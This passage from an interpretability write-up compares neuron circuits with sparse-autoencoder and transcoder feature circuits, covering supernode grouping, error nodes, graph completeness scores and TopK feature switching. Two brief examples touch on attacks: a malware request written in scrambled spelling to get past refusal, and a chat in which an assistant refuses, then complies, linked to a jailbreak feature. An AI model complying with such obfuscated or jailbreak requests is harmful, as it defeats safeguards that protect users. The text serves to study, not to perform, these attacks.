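4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and features that behave inconsistently stay out.

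The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" was larger than usual, with 1,182 features. Automatic grouping put 458 of them into eight supernodes, while a hand-made version of the graph has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic version has a similar number of groups but 22 times as many features in them. Those features carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the hand-made version. A count of supernodes should therefore come with the number of features inside them.

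Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They describe each neuron by how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the likeliest output tokens. Let $p_c$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' inputs on prompt $c$, and $q_c$ that of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

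$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c+q_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. The harmonic mean favours neurons that match on both sides. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.32, not the ordinary average of 0.5, and neurons with opposite effects on the output get zero.

The formula also gives a similarity of zero to two neurons that never occur in the same circuit. Applied to features, it would treat two narrow versions of "during" as unrelated if they were never active together. The clustering step could still join them through a third feature that resembles both, but the method is poorly suited to undoing this kind of splitting.

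Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, so it isn't a finding about the model either. They used 64 groups for questions about state capitals. The groups scored only 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so many neurons could have gone into a neighbouring group. The method also favours groups of similar size, which limits how much influence any one group can have.

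Some of the groups still had distinct effects. Setting the group for "Dallas" and "Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Doing the same to most other groups had little effect, which serves as a rough control.

### Telling a real unit from an arbitrary one

Merging non-negative scores can't raise n90, so a lower n90 after grouping needs no explanation. For example, if 100 features have equal shares, n90 is 90. Putting them at random into ten groups of ten lowers n90 to 9.

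Random groups of equal size show how much n90 falls from grouping alone, but a larger fall doesn't show that a method has grouped features by what they do. Suppose ten strong features have 9% of the influence each and 90 weak ones share the remaining 10%. A method that puts all the strong features in one group gets an n90 of 1, while random groups of ten average about 7. Sorting the features by score and cutting the list into tens would also give 1, without using any information about what the features do. The control groups therefore have to match the real ones in influence as well as size, and the test should use an intervention rather than the scores that shaped the groups.

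In tests of this kind, Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups for one entity, amplify those for another, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. One control uses random features from outside all the concept groups, with the same number in each layer as the groups being tested. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

| Questions about | Concept groups | Random sets |
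|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control added the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the concept groups. It succeeded only 4.2% of the time for states and 4.4% for books. Influence scores alone evidently don't identify the features that carry a concept.

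The success rates for concept groups are somewhat inflated, because Birardi and Paulo count a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, and they search for a suitable strength when the default fails. With all three kinds of group and the default strength, the rate for states was 31.5%, still far above the random sets. In three of the four domains, however, random sets suppressed the original answer more than the concept groups did, so a large drop from ablating a group would have been poor evidence that the group was real.

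These controls show that the grouped features are relevant, but they don't test the boundaries between groups. One test would be to shuffle the 458 features of the Dallas graph among its eight supernodes, keeping the size and layers of each, and repeat the interventions on new prompts. Another would be to amplify each half of a group separately, at a strength that gives the same total contribution. If the members are fragments of one unit, the two halves should have similar effects.

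The features for "during" probably have similar effects on the output, since they all promote the same word, but their inputs differ because each responds to different contexts. Merging them makes sense for counting what produces the word at the last step, but it hides the differences that explain why the model produced "during" in a particular sentence.

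## How do unexplained error terms affect the comparison?

Learned features never reproduce a model's activations exactly, and error nodes represent the difference. Suppose 30 features and four error nodes share the credit for an output. The number of units needed to account for 90% of the credit, n90, can be 27, 29 or about 3,030, depending only on how the researcher counts the errors. Neurons avoid this problem because they add up to the MLP's output exactly. A circuit of features may therefore be small partly because it omits some of the computation.

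### Where an error node comes from

An error node holds the difference $\varepsilon$ between an activation and its reconstruction from the features. If an MLP's output is (3, 1) and the features reconstruct it as (2.5, 1.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2).

The subtraction gives the error's value but not its cause. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector, from which one can calculate how much each earlier node adds to the feature's activation. The error has no encoder, so Ameisen and colleagues draw error nodes with edges to later nodes but no inputs, and write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". The model did compute the missing part from earlier activations, but the graph doesn't show how. Marks and colleagues treat the error as a function of the activation at its site, which lets them estimate edges into error nodes as well as out of them, although nobody can interpret the error nodes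 themselves.

An error node also holds far more than a feature does. In Pythia-70M, each one is a vector of 512 numbers. With dictionaries at three sites in each of the six layers, there are 18 error nodes per token position with 9,216 numbers between them. Keeping one error node in a circuit restores all 512 of its numbers. Its first-order attribution score, however, is a single net figure:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} g_k\,\Delta\varepsilon_k$$

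where $g_k$ is the gradient at coordinate $k$ and $\Delta\varepsilon_k$ is the change in the error there. If four coordinates contribute 3, −2, 1 and −2 and the rest contribute nothing, the node scores 0, although the absolute contributions add up to 8. An error node can therefore come near the bottom of a ranking while its parts have large effects in opposite directions.

Neurons leave no remainder unless the researcher discards some of them, for example by setting weak activations to zero.

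### Counting, removing or freezing the errors

Marks and colleagues count each error node as one unit, which favours features in a raw count. They used this rule when they compared fewer than 100 nodes with about 1,500 output coordinates. They measured faithfulness from layer 2 upwards, where a five-token sentence has 60 error nodes. A circuit of fewer than 100 nodes could include all 60, and the 30,720 numbers they contain would count as only 60 units. The number of error nodes a circuit needs depends on the SAEs. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect came from error nodes.

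They also tested the circuits with the error nodes removed. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, and the circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness however many features they kept. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage, probably because attention and MLP outputs are added to the residual stream, so a signal already in the stream can bypass their dictionaries. The output of a residual-stream dictionary, however, replaces everything that later layers read, and the signal then has to pass through the next layer's dictionary too. If each of four residual-stream dictionaries lost 10% of a signal, only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, would remain.

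Removing errors is thus a severe test for features, and it does not apply to neurons. But one result from Pythia-70M favours features. Ablating a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, even with all the errors left in place. The errors therefore did not carry enough information to choose the verb without those features.

Li and Subramani took a third approach with Gemma-2-2B. They computed each error on the original prompt and kept it fixed while they ablated features. Their circuits average 226 features, but that count leaves out 26 error vectors per token position, each with 2,304 numbers. The frozen errors also preserve information about the original prompt, which can limit the damage from ablating features. Neuron circuits have no error terms, so this biases the ablation test against features. In a test that keeps only the circuit,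 freezing the errors would instead favor features, because the errors would supply part of the answer without adding to the count.

The frozen errors alone can't account for the model's answers, because ablating each example's own top features on indirect object identification still reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Error terms may also have affected the near tie between neurons and SAE features that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, since any error that stays in the model but isn't counted as a unit makes the feature circuits look smaller.

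### How far the count can move

In the example with 30 features and four error nodes, each feature has a share of 0.02 and each error node a share of 0.1, so the features hold 60% of the attribution and the errors 40%. The last column of the table assumes that each unit's share equals its contribution to the output and that these contributions are additive.

| Treatment of the errors | n90 of the scores | Smallest circuit with 90% of the output |
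|---|---|---|
| Each error is one unit | 29 | 29 units |
| Errors removed | 27 | none, since the features supply only 60% |
| Errors frozen and not counted | 27 | 25 features |
| Errors spread evenly over 4,000 neurons | 3,030 | 3,030 units |

Suppose four error terms hold 0.4 of the total attribution and 30 features share the other 0.6 equally. If we count each error as a unit, reaching 90% takes 29 units, made up of the four errors and 25 features. If we drop the errors and rescale the rest, each feature has a share of 1/30, and reaching 90% takes 27 features. If we spread the errors evenly over 4,000 neurons, each neuron gets 0.0001, and reaching 90% takes all 30 features and 3,000 neurons, or 3,030 units.

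Removing the errors makes the scores look slightly more concentrated in one column, but makes a 90% circuit impossible in the other. The effective number, computed from the same scores, rises from 26 with the errors as units to 30 without them, so by this measure the scores look more spread out. If the errors are spread over 4,000 neurons, the effective number is 416.

The counts of 29 and 3,030 bound what better dictionaries might find, provided that each error splits into non-negative parts and into no more than 4,000 parts in total. The lower bound is correct if each error node hides a single unknown feature. For the upper bound, suppose that $F$ features hold all but a share $E$ of the attribution, and the errors split into $N$ equal parts, each smaller than any feature. Then, if $E$ is more than 0.1,

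$$n_{90} = F + N\,\frac{E-0.1}{E}$$

In the example, n90 is $30 + 0.75N$, so it depends almost entirely on N, which nobody knows. But if the errors held 10% or less, the features alone would reach 90%, and n90 would be at most 30 no matter how finely the errors split.

A threshold below the features' share is therefore much safer. Reaching 60% in the example takes 14 units if each error is a single node and 30 if the errors are spread over the neurons. That range is narrow enough to be useful, unlike the range from 29 to 3,030.

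### Two scores for how much a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both are easiest to understand with the random walk backwards from the output, which stops at a token or an error node. The replacement score, $R$, is the probability that the walk ends at a token. The graph completeness score, $C$, is the share of all steps that do not lead to an error node:

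$$R = \sum_{\text{tokens } s} B_{ts}, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_j I_j\,(1-q_j)}{\sum_j I_j}$$

$B_{ts}$ is the influence of token $s$ on the output $t$. The second formula sums over the nodes $j$ that have inputs, where $I_j$ is the node's influence (1 for the output) and $q_j$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Higher is better for both scores, unlike the completeness of a circuit under ablation.

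Suppose an output gets 25% of its input from a token and 75% from a feature, which gets 60% of its input from the token and 40% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.70. A walk back from the output has 1.75 steps on average, of which 0.30 lead to the error node, so the completeness score is 1.45/1.75, or 0.83.

If a second feature sits between the token and the first feature and, like the first, gets 40% of its input from an error node, the replacement score falls to 0.52, but completeness falls only to 0.78. Completeness falls less because it gives partial credit for each explained step, while the replacement score counts only routes that are entirely free of errors.

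Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for transcoders with 10 million features in the 18-layer model.

| | Graph completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

At a single step, the two kinds of transcoder lose nearly the same amount to errors. Over a whole route, 39% of the influence starts at an error node in the cross-layer graph and 63% in the per-layer graph. The difference comes mostly from the number of steps, and simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If every step had the same chance of avoiding an error, routes of 2.3 and 3.7 steps would give

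$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These values are close to 0.61 and 0.37. This is an unpublished check, and it is rough because the lengths come from a prompt about capital cities, the scores come from a different prompt, and real steps are not equally likely to meet an error.

An exact relation needs no path lengths from elsewhere. A walk can reach an error node only once, because it stops there, so the expected number of steps into error nodes is $1-R$. If $L$ is the mean length of all walks, including those that end at errors, then

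$$1 - C = \frac{1-R}{L}$$

The reported scores give an $L$ of about 2.0 for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer graph. So routes are longer with per-layer transcoders on this prompt too, and this difference accounts for almost all of the gap in replacement scores.

A node count should be reported with one of these scores, because pruning can shrink a graph by moving influence into the unexplained part. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. On the acronym prompt, heavier pruning lowers completeness from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. The smallest graph is the easiest to read, but 42% of its influence-weighted inputs come from errors and discarded nodes.

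In some cases, error nodes leave very few features to count. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active. But nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. A list of the remaining features would be short because the dictionary fails on unusual text, not because few units produce the refusal.

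### How large the errors are in other models

Reconstruction error is a cruder measure, but more studies report it. Two of these studies, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), add Pythia-160M and a larger Qwen model to the comparison.

| Study | Model | Dictionary | Unexplained |
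|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | SAEs at three sites per layer | 1–15% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | cross-layer transcoder | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | cross-layer transcoder | 21.7% |
| Li and Subramani | Gemma-2-2B | SAEs on the residual stream | 6–53% |
| Karl Li | Pythia-70M and 160M | public TopK SAEs on the residual stream | 6–17% |
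| Der and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | SAE on single tokens | 16% |

Within Gemma, the SAE for layer 0 leaves 6% of the variance on the task prompts unexplained, while the SAE for layer 22 leaves 53%. The same number of features can therefore describe most of the activation in one layer and less than half of it in another.

Percentages of variance also understate the size of errors, because variance depends on squared length. An error that accounts for 15% of the variance is typically 39% as long as the activation's deviation from its average, and one that accounts for 53% is typically 73% as long. Attribution scores are proportional to length, not its square, so an error node can have a larger share of the attribution than of the variance.

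The percentages aren't fully comparable either. Der and colleagues divide the squared error by the total squared size of the activation, whereas Karl Li divides it by the variance around the average activation. With a squared length of 9 for the average, a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5, the first method gives 5% and the second gives 50%.

The comparison also depends on what the dictionary is meant to reconstruct. Der and colleagues trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. They estimate that a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for a single-token SAE. The turn-level SAE left 9.7% of the averaged activation unexplained. On single tokens, however, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activation, so reconstructing every activation as zero would have been more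 accurate. The 25-fold reduction in nodes is possible because the features no longer have to describe what distinguishes one token from the next.

### What the errors contain

Whether better dictionaries would raise the count depends on what the errors hold. An error may contain features that the dictionary never learned, and each of those would be a new unit. It may also contain part of a feature that the dictionary already has. Suppose a feature's true strength is $s$ and training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the activation $f$:

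$$(s-f)^2 + \lambda f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the feature gets an activation of 0.8, and the missing 0.2 goes into the error along the feature's direction. Returning that 0.2 to the feature would shrink the error without adding a unit. If all the errors in the 30-feature example were of this kind and affected every feature equally, the right answer would be 27.

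*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error. The paper suggests that the predictable half contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, and that the SAE itself introduces much of the rest. The error introduced by the SAE corrects a mistake in the reconstruction, so it may have no counterpart in the model's own computation. Splitting it among thousands of neurons would then exaggerate how widely that computation is distributed. This makes the upper bound of 3,030 less plausible, but we can't tell from it how many features the predictable half would add.

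Errors can also do harm out of proportion to their size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found that replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random directions were too weak a baseline. SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect when compared with a baseline closer to the way real activations vary.

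Both results affect how to interpret tests that remove error nodes. A drop in faithfulness may mean that the errors held information about the task, or that removing them gave later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Moving the activation by the same distance in a realistic but irrelevant direction would help separate these explanations. Without such a control, the damage in Pythia-70M is an upper limit on how much task information the residual-stream errors held.

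Even a small error doesn't guarantee that the features describe the right thing. Der and colleagues used Qwen to analyse a 14-turn conversation from an existing chat dataset, in which an assistant first refuses, then complies, and finally produces repetitive text. The graph with turn-level features linked the repetition to a feature for jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules. The token-level graph had no feature for adversarial prompts and linked the repetition to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format. These other features took the place of the missing concept, so the explanation had no obvious gap.

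### When features switch on or off

Freezing the errors assumes that an intervention changes only the features. Karl Li shows that this assumption can fail badly for TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE scores every feature, uses the $k$ highest positive scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. In the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, $k$ is 16 out of 32,768 features. The number of active features per token is therefore a design choice, not a finding about the model.

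If three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9 and $k$ is 2, their activations are (5, 3, 0). If ablating a feature in the previous layer moves the scores to 4.9, 2.8 and 3, the second feature switches off and the third switches on, so the activations become (4.9, 0, 3). A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection of features and predicts (4.9, 2.8, 0). This prediction misses nearly all of the change in activations, although no score moved by more than 0.2.

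Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations on average. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error of the standard graph was 0.739, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

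Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selects the top $k$ again. This lowered the median error to 0.121. The standard graph did much better on a pair of ReLU SAEs, with an error of 0.075, because a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping to the level of the cutoff. It also did well when the intervention reduced a feature by only 10%. Large errors thus arise mainly when researchers combine TopK dictionaries with strong interventions such as ablation, which circuit tests use.

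More accurate feature activations did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. In a subject-verb agreement test with 4,893 interventions, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into layer 4 and kept the reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention. The mean error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

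The frozen error explains this. If the three features in the example have directions at right angles, switching one off and another on changes the reconstruction by a vector of length 4.2. The model's own activation may have changed much less. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction that came from switching features changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation. With the error frozen, nothing cancels the excess, so the rest of the model receives a larger change than the one that occurred in the activation.

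The loss grows when a prediction passes through more than one dictionary. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later from the features of the middle layer, ignoring any change in that layer's error term. The prediction error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, which is about as bad as predicting no change. Following the same change through the residual stream, without converting it into features, gave a prediction error of 0.053.

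Frozen errors complicate the comparison in Gemma-2-2B. Li and Subramani also froze the errors, and their SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function whose output jumps from zero to a threshold value. Ablating features in one layer could therefore switch features in later layers on or off, and the frozen errors would not change to compensate. Some of the damage would then come from the test itself, making feature circuits look more important than they are. The frozen errors also preserve information, which makes the circuits look less important, and no experiment has measured which effect is larger. Karl Li tested TopK and ReLU dictionaries but not JumpReLU ones. Repeating the ablations with errors that update after each intervention would show how much freezing them changes the results.

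Inactive features can matter even before any intervention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model answers therefore requires explaining why the declining features are inactive. Attribution graphs include only active features by default, so these features aren't counted. They don't appear in the error nodes either, since a feature that is correctly inactive leaves nothing to reconstruct. A graph can thus have a perfect replacement score and still omit features whose suppression determined the output.

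Which features fall just short of the cutoff also depends on chance. Li trained the same kind of SAE several times from different random starts and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's. Using all of the second run's features recovered 85% of the part of the graph that involved the first run's active features, while using only its active features recovered 47%. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the loss, so most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Two runs can therefore have the same number of active features on a token while one leaves out much of what the other includes.
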